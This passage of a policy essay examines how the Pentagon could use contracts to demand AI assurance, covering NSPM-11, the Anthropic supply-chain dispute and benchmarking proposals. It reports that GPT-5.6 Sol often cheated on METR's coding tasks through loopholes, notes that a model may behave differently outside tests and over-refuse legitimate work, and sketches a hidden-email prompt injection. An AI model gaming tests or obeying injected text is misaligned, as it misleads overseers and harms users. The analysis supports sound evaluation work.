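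On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide mandate. Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) accepts that agencies depend heavily on commercial products but makes each agency head responsible for their security. The memo criticized "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes," according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may still use the attestation form, according to MeriTalk.

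The mandate lasted about 19 months, which is too short to show whether attestation would have made software safer. But a customer far larger than the Pentagon abandoned the requirement before most suppliers had adjusted to it. That reversal and the suspension of CMMC's inspections give an AI company some reason to wait before redesigning its work around a new defense clause.

### Testing continuously

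The other way to avoid the delay is to keep testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon test AI models before it awards a contract and keep testing them in use. The Pentagon would build its own benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, and store the results centrally so that officials could compare successive versions of a model. A specialist team would also attack the models before deployment. According to the memo, the Pentagon lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

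Automated tests are much faster than an Orange Book evaluation. If a developer updates its model, the Pentagon could run several thousand questions through the new version that night and flag any drop in its scores. This would deal with the Orange Book's problem of outdated grades.

It would also miss a lot, because a benchmark covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. The memo says experts haven't agreed how often to retest a deployed model. It also calls for testing people and models together, which can reveal problems that a score for the AI alone would miss. In a military program on autonomous air combat, for example, test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

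Money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding qualified testers. The memo proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, which would bring the total to a tenth of the ceiling on a single 2025 contract. Benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions, according to the memo, so $20 million might cover only a handful of models a year, but the Pentagon could easily afford more.

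### What a test of an AI model measures

Both approaches assume that somebody has good tests. METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how difficult good testing is. OpenAI gave the evaluators unusually good access, including to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the horizon from how often the model succeeds at each one. A model with a three-hour horizon has about an even chance on a task that takes a skilled person three hours.

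GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which here means that it broke a task's rules or used a loophole to get a passing score. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate depended heavily on what the evaluators did with these attempts, according to the figures in R&D World:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
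| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the confidence interval equals more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, leaving little evidence of where the model starts to fail. METR said it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

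How evaluators should score cheating depends on why they want the number. METR's usual rule, which counts every cheating attempt as a failure, makes sense for a customer who wants a working program, not one that only fools the test. But if evaluators are worried about what a dangerous model could achieve, the rule may understate its abilities, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a loophole.

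This would be a serious problem in a contract. Suppose the Pentagon required the strictest security for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if cheating counts as failure, but not under either of the other rules. The developer's lawyers would argue for the first rule and could point out that it is METR's own. A contract could specify the rule in advance, but its drafters would need to foresee how the next model will misbehave.

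The evaluation was still useful because a buyer should know if a model cheats at a high rate, which may matter more than the time horizon if the model will work without close supervision. But METR could report only the cheating it detected, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. A contract could give the Pentagon's evaluators the right to test a model and report to officials without the developer's approval, but it couldn't make an unreliable measurement reliable.

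### Choi's criticism of NIST's standards

Choi's article makes a more general case against relying on measurement. He argues that NIST's modern frameworks for cybersecurity, software and AI aren't really standards, because they let each organization decide what to do. For example, under the cybersecurity framework, an organization should deal with newly found vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. The detailed controls it refers to leave the response time and the frequency of monitoring "organization-defined," so a company that fixes flaws within a day and one that takes a year can both claim to follow the framework. The AI framework likewise leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

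Choi thinks this vagueness reflects NIST's own experience. In the 1970s and 1980s, NIST wrote detailed guidance on how to document, plan and test software, but most developers ignored it. Some of the guidance assumed that a team would plan everything before writing any code, which tended to produce late, expensive programs that didn't do what users needed. NIST eventually conceded that no single testing technique could guarantee correct software. The underlying problem was that experts didn't agree on best practice, so NIST had no consensus to turn into a standard.

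Lipner's 2024 article is the most useful reply to Choi, although Lipner was answering Dempsey's proposal to make software companies legally liable for flaws. He thinks a general framework has to be vague because a detailed one goes out of date. For example, Microsoft's 2011 security manual listed 32 memory errors that programmers had to fix whenever a particular version of Microsoft's development software reported them. The list was valuable at the time, but Microsoft later replaced the software, and the list was never much use to companies with other tools or programming languages. Lipner would therefore have each company write its own detailed rules, publish them and answer for any failure to follow them.

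*Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) offers another explanation of why standards haven't worked. It points out that good secure coding standards already exist, but nobody enforces them and companies often skip them to save money and release products sooner. If this is right, enforcement through contracts could help even without a better standard. This explanation is probably right about many basic flaws, but it doesn't answer Choi's point about practices on which experts disagree.

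For the Pentagon, Lipner and Choi are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Choi mainly objects to treating compliance with a NIST framework as proof in court that a company took reasonable care. A contract has a narrower purpose, and the buyer can set the specific requirements that NIST leaves open. It can require a supplier to fix critical flaws within, say, 14 days, even if no single deadline would suit every company. This would work best for weight security, where the Pentagon can specify who has access and how quickly a company must respond to a break-in. It would work much less well for a property such as honesty, because nobody knows what number to require.

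Choi himself is more hopeful about AI than about software in general. He suggests that standards could be easier to agree on for AI because its methods are highly mathematical, only a few companies lead the field, and they use a fairly narrow range of techniques. He compares AI with encryption in this respect, but the comparison seems doubtful for frontier models. An encryption algorithm performs one function, and cryptographers can compare the strength of two algorithms mathematically. A language model is also a mathematical object, but the Pentagon wants to know how it will behave when it gets an ambiguous order or finds a loophole. METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was deciding what should count as success, which better mathematics wouldn't have settled.

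### Rule-makers with wider reach

If the Pentagon is too small a customer, a government that regulates the whole market may have more influence. The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, whether or not any government buys them. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $2.1 billion, more than ten times the ceiling of a 2025 Pentagon contract. Giving up the European market would also cost a developer much more than declining a defense contract.

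The Act also partly avoids the problem of speed. It places continuing duties on these developers, so a company doesn't have to wait for a regulator to grade each model before selling it. But the Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so it depends on the same imperfect tests as the Pentagon would.

Illinois's audit law is another alternative, although a single state has less market power than the EU and Congress could override the law. Like the EU's rules, it doesn't depend on a company wanting to sell to the government. Demand for audits could also help create a supply of trained assessors, which CMMC lacked, and the Pentagon could later hire them or rely on their work.

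Defense contracts can still add to what regulators require. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a version of a model built only for the Pentagon. European and U.S. state officials also generally lack access to American intelligence about who is trying to steal model weights. The Pentagon could accept the evidence companies already prepare for regulators, at little extra cost to the companies, and use its contracts to add the tests that only people with security clearances can run.

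## Whether the Pentagon would ask for the right assurances

The Pentagon could have strong influence over AI companies and still do little for the public if it asked for the wrong things. The Orange Book had this problem, since businesses had little use for its mandatory controls. In 2026 the Trump administration put many of its demands on AI suppliers in writing. It wants models that work reliably, that no supplier can switch off, and that the military can use for anything the law allows. Most businesses would also like a reliable model that keeps running. But the demand for unrestricted use has led to a long court fight with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

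### What NSPM-11 demands

President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026, for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them to assure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines the four terms roughly as follows:

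- A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- A robust system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some that its designers didn't intend it for.
- A steerable system lets people shape its internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- A controllable system lets people monitor what it does and correct it.

Suppose the Army uses a model to plan fuel deliveries. The model is reliable if it gets ordinary deliveries right, and robust if it still produces workable plans when a storm closes half the roads. It is steerable if planners can make it put field hospitals first, and controllable if an officer can spot and cancel a bad order before the trucks leave. A civilian freight company would want all four properties too.

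These definitions leave the choice of objectives to the buyer, so a model that faithfully carried out a reckless plan could satisfy all four. Trump's memorandum relies on the law and the chain of command to keep the objectives acceptable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that nobody has settled whether AI companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what is acceptable. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

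Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is mostly sensible, because a unit under fire shouldn't lose a tool over a billing dispute. But a supplier can have good reasons to intervene. If a developer discovered that its model obeys commands hidden in foreign documents, it could replace a bank's model that afternoon, but it would need the military's approval before replacing the military's.

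NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including subcontractors. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it. In principle, agencies could use this rule to punish a company that keeps delivering unreliable models. But the policies also cover ideological bias and a supplier's power to disable its product, so officials have a lot of discretion over which conduct to punish.

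According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Biden administration had NIST run voluntary tests of frontier models, while Trump brings the testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. However, Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that NSPM-11 drops its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Officials had until October 3 to submit baseline security practices and standard testing methods, and they will publish the methods only where they consider it appropriate. If the methods are classified, civilian companies can't read them as they could the Orange Book, so they can't adopt them.

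### Lawful use and "unbiased" answers

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The agreements the department announced in May extend a similar idea to classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight suppliers (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". Breaking Defense (2026) reports that their AI can now run on networks for secret data and on the most highly classified systems. A single legal test is convenient for commanders, who already have lawyers to interpret the law and would otherwise have to learn eight companies' rules.

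Some of the department's most detailed contract language for AI concerns political bias. On October 20, John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, sent buyers templates for applying the administration's "unbiased AI" rules to large language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate its answers in favor of an ideological position. Suppliers may have to provide usage policies, model documentation and a way to report suspect answers, and officials can ask for more information about training and safeguards when the use is risky. Suppliers have 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation.

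The templates implement OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memo that requires such terms in every new contract for a language model. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* says that agencies should be able to terminate a contract for default if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. The terms may therefore not cover the classified systems where a false answer could do the most damage.

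Under the truth-seeking principle, a model asked by an officer which country started a border clash should make clear that the evidence is disputed, not repeat one government's account as fact. A hospital would want the same behavior from a model that discusses a diagnosis, and testers can measure it with questions whose answers they know. Neutrality is much harder to test because people first have to agree on what a neutral answer is. Hegseth's January strategy similarly demanded "model objectivity". In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton, the institute's head of technology policy, accepts that the military needs accurate output but asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

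The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has retreated from this language. FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* reports that GSA cut the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of its own AI clause after two rounds of public comment. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said the changes showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) makes a related complaint about the Pentagon's templates. It reports that officials could apply the templates' broad wording unevenly, which might deter smaller suppliers.

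Buyers have ready-made clauses for ideological neutrality but none yet for protecting model weights. This is partly because the budget office had already written most of the neutrality rules and set a deadline, while Congress set no deadline for the security framework under section 1513. Weight security is also harder to specify. Still, the difference suggests that the Pentagon can write AI clauses fairly quickly when the White House insists on them.

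### The Anthropic dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed one of its $200 million agreements with the company.

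That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded contract drafts with Undersecretary Emil Michael for months. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused on February 26.

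The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, section 3252 of the defense title of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. But on the morning of March 4, Michael was still emailing Amodei about their latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

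The Pentagon mainly argued that commanders can't depend on a tool whose maker might change or withhold it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael's reasons were Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses, its ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the incident to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

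Michael also declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If Anthropic did propose this, officers' objection is understandable, since they might have had to phone a company in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, argues more generally that a supplier the military can't do without shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses.

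Anthropic had two reasons. It believed that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't foresee, so a use could be lawful and still be dangerous. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic gave evidence that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests every new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence.

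Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The case under section 3252 went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that Anthropic didn't fit that section's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing them publicly. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

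The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, even if their intentions are noble. Anthropic may be unable to change an installed model, but it shapes the next one through training, and the military can't use the same version forever. Katsas also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

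The rulings conflict less over the statutes than they seem to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court accepted that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. But the court read the 2018 law more broadly. The courts do disagree about why the government acted.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude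 out of its own systems and contractors' defense work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### Does the Pentagon penalize a supplier's safeguards?

Whether the Pentagon would ask for the right assurances depends on the safeguard. For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring software can't block anything. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. So the military had a version with weaker technical safeguards before the dispute began.

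The dispute was over Anthropic's usage policy, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. The department had not treated the policy as a security risk while vetting the company. It penalized Anthropic only after the company refused to give it the final say and defended that refusal in public. Little in the case suggests that a developer would lose defense business by guarding its weights or testing its models more carefully.

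The appeals court's reasoning could apply more widely, though. The majority noted that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. Every developer does this to some extent, so every developer has the power that the court accepted as a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic makes much the same argument, though the company, unlike Henderson, has an interest in making it.

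A developer might still get the Pentagon to accept safeguards that leave final decisions to the military. Lin's order mentions an internal memo in which Amodei reportedly dismissed a "safety layer" as "safety theater." OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed on that layer. Amodei was criticizing a rival, so his description isn't reliable evidence of how well the layer works. But if the agreement exists, it shows that the department will sign a contract that includes some safeguards.

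There is less evidence that the Pentagon rewards safeguards. Anthropic's limits did not stop it from winning work in 2025, but nothing in Lin's account suggests that they helped. A single dispute involving so much personal and political hostility is also a poor guide to how the department generally treats suppliers. Still, other companies will have noticed the dispute, and any considering a similar limit now have good reason to leave it out.

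### The pull toward commercial terms

The Pentagon also wants to buy AI quickly and without many special requirements. NSPM-11 tells agencies to adapt commercial models, and gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that staff get the most advanced models from several suppliers. Section 803 of the House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would also limit the clauses officials can put into contracts for commercial products. There's a decent case for such a limit, since each special clause gives a company with plenty of civilian customers another reason not to bid.

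But most assurance requirements are special clauses, and a limit would probably affect them unevenly. The existing rules for commercial subcontracts allow clauses that implement a statute or an executive order. If section 803 ends up with a similar exception, the security rules under section 1513 would still apply, as would the unbiased AI terms, which come from an executive order. But a contracting officer might not be able to ask for a hazard analysis of a model that schedules aircraft repairs, because no statute requires one. Congress could therefore end up making engineering requirements harder to impose while protecting the political ones.

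The department isn't consistent about wanting commercial terms, either. An ordinary business that buys Claude accepts Anthropic's usage policy, and the "any lawful use" wording removes that kind of term. This isn't improper, since large customers often negotiate. But a buyer that insists on one unusual clause because it considers the clause essential can't easily argue that safety clauses are too much to ask of a commercial company.

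### Six kinds of assurance

Researchers at MITRE proposed a framework for assuring military AI in 2025. It is a useful guide to the military's view, although MITRE advises the Pentagon and doesn't set its policy. Under the framework, the people running a program state, as claims, what has to be true of the system, gather evidence for each claim, and judge whether they can be confident that the system will achieve its mission without unacceptable risks.

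One hypothetical claim is that a model finds nine out of ten missile launchers in satellite photographs of snowy terrain. Test photographs could support that claim directly. A claim that nobody has secretly altered the model would need other evidence, such as access records. This approach suits the military because it ties assurance to a particular mission, and it could suit a hospital for the same reason. But the hospital would have to start with its own claims, because evidence about missile launchers wouldn't help it decide whether to trust the model with prescriptions.

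The table compares six kinds of assurance the Pentagon could ask for. The last column covers only department-wide requirements, and individual contracts may contain more.

| Assurance | Does the military need it? | Do civilians need it? | Can anyone test it? | Does a contract require it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Yes; a thief could use the model or study it for weaknesses | Yes; criminals could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy | Partly; testers can check access and attempt break-ins, but can't prove that a foreign intelligence agency would fail | Not yet; section 1513 orders rules |
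| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes, but only if the reports reach them or change the product | Partly; auditors can check reports, but may not learn of unreported incidents | For cyber incidents that affect defense information; not generally for dangerous model behavior |
| Resistance to attack | Yes | Yes | Partly; testers can find weaknesses but can't show that none remain | NSPM-11 orders security testing, but there is no well-known standard clause |
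| Controllability | Yes, by the chain of command | Yes, by the user and often the developer | Partly; a model may behave differently outside the test | NSPM-11 orders it, through contracts or other means |
| Hazard analysis in the manner of MIL-STD-882 | Yes, especially for weapons | Yes, where a mistake could injure someone | Reviewers can check the work, but not easily whether it missed a hazard | Only if the contract cites the standard and names the tasks |
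| Limits on use | Disputed; the department wants only legal limits | Yes, especially on surveillance | Only with records of use, or by testing refusals built into the model | No; officials must require "any lawful use" |

Incident reporting is harder for AI than it may appear from the table, because the developer often can't see the incident. Anthropic has no access to the military's prompts, so it would not know if Claude Gov invented a convoy route or followed a hidden instruction. The department would also need a duty to report failures to the developer, though secrecy would prevent it from reporting some of them. S. 5601 covers reports from suppliers to the Pentagon, which are more useful for thefts and for problems that developers find in their own tests.

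GSA's AI contracting clause is a partial precedent. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that since October 19 the clause has required notices of incidents and changes to the model, and that contractors must pass certain requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data. A contractor that builds on someone else's model still has these duties, even though it doesn't control the model. The clause applies only to GSA purchases where government data goes into or comes out of the model, so it isn't a Pentagon requirement. But it suggests that officials can put notice duties into contracts for mostly commercial products.

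Hazard analysis probably fits the developer of a general model less well. The method starts from a particular system and the accidents it could cause, and the developer may not know whether a customer will use its model to write emails or to schedule engine repairs. The contractor that builds the repair scheduling system can ask what happens if the model skips an inspection, and then have a mechanic approve every change to the schedule. This would make the aircraft safer without changing the model. Civilian industries could copy the practice, as rail regulators did with the original standard, but it wouldn't spread just because the developer sells the same model to everyone.

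### Where military and public needs coincide

On security and controllability, the public needs much of what the military needs. This gives supporters of using defense contracts to set AI standards a good reply to the charge that the Pentagon would ask for the wrong things. For example, a foreign agent could send an email with hidden text telling an AI assistant to forward every document it can read. The attack would work equally well against an Army supply office and a hospital, and a developer that trained its main model to resist it would protect both.

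NSPM-11 also tells the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others to offer willing AI companies threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, and help with vetting staff and securing data centers. Because companies choose to accept this help, it may improve their security, and so protect their civilian customers, more than a contract clause they try to satisfy as cheaply as possible.

The military's and the public's needs overlap less on controllability, because the two may want different people in control. Everyone benefits if a user can stop a model that has begun deleting files. But the public also relies on developers to withdraw a faulty model, or to cut off a customer who is using it to plan a crime. The military understandably wants to rule out that kind of intervention in its own systems. Building the same independence from developers into public products would make them less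 safe.

The Pentagon's needs also differ from the public's when it comes to refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A CDC scientist may need to know how to grow a dangerous microbe, though a model should probably refuse to tell a stranger. The Pentagon likewise has many legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. It therefore has little reason to pay for better refusals, and the public would have to get that protection from regulators or developers.
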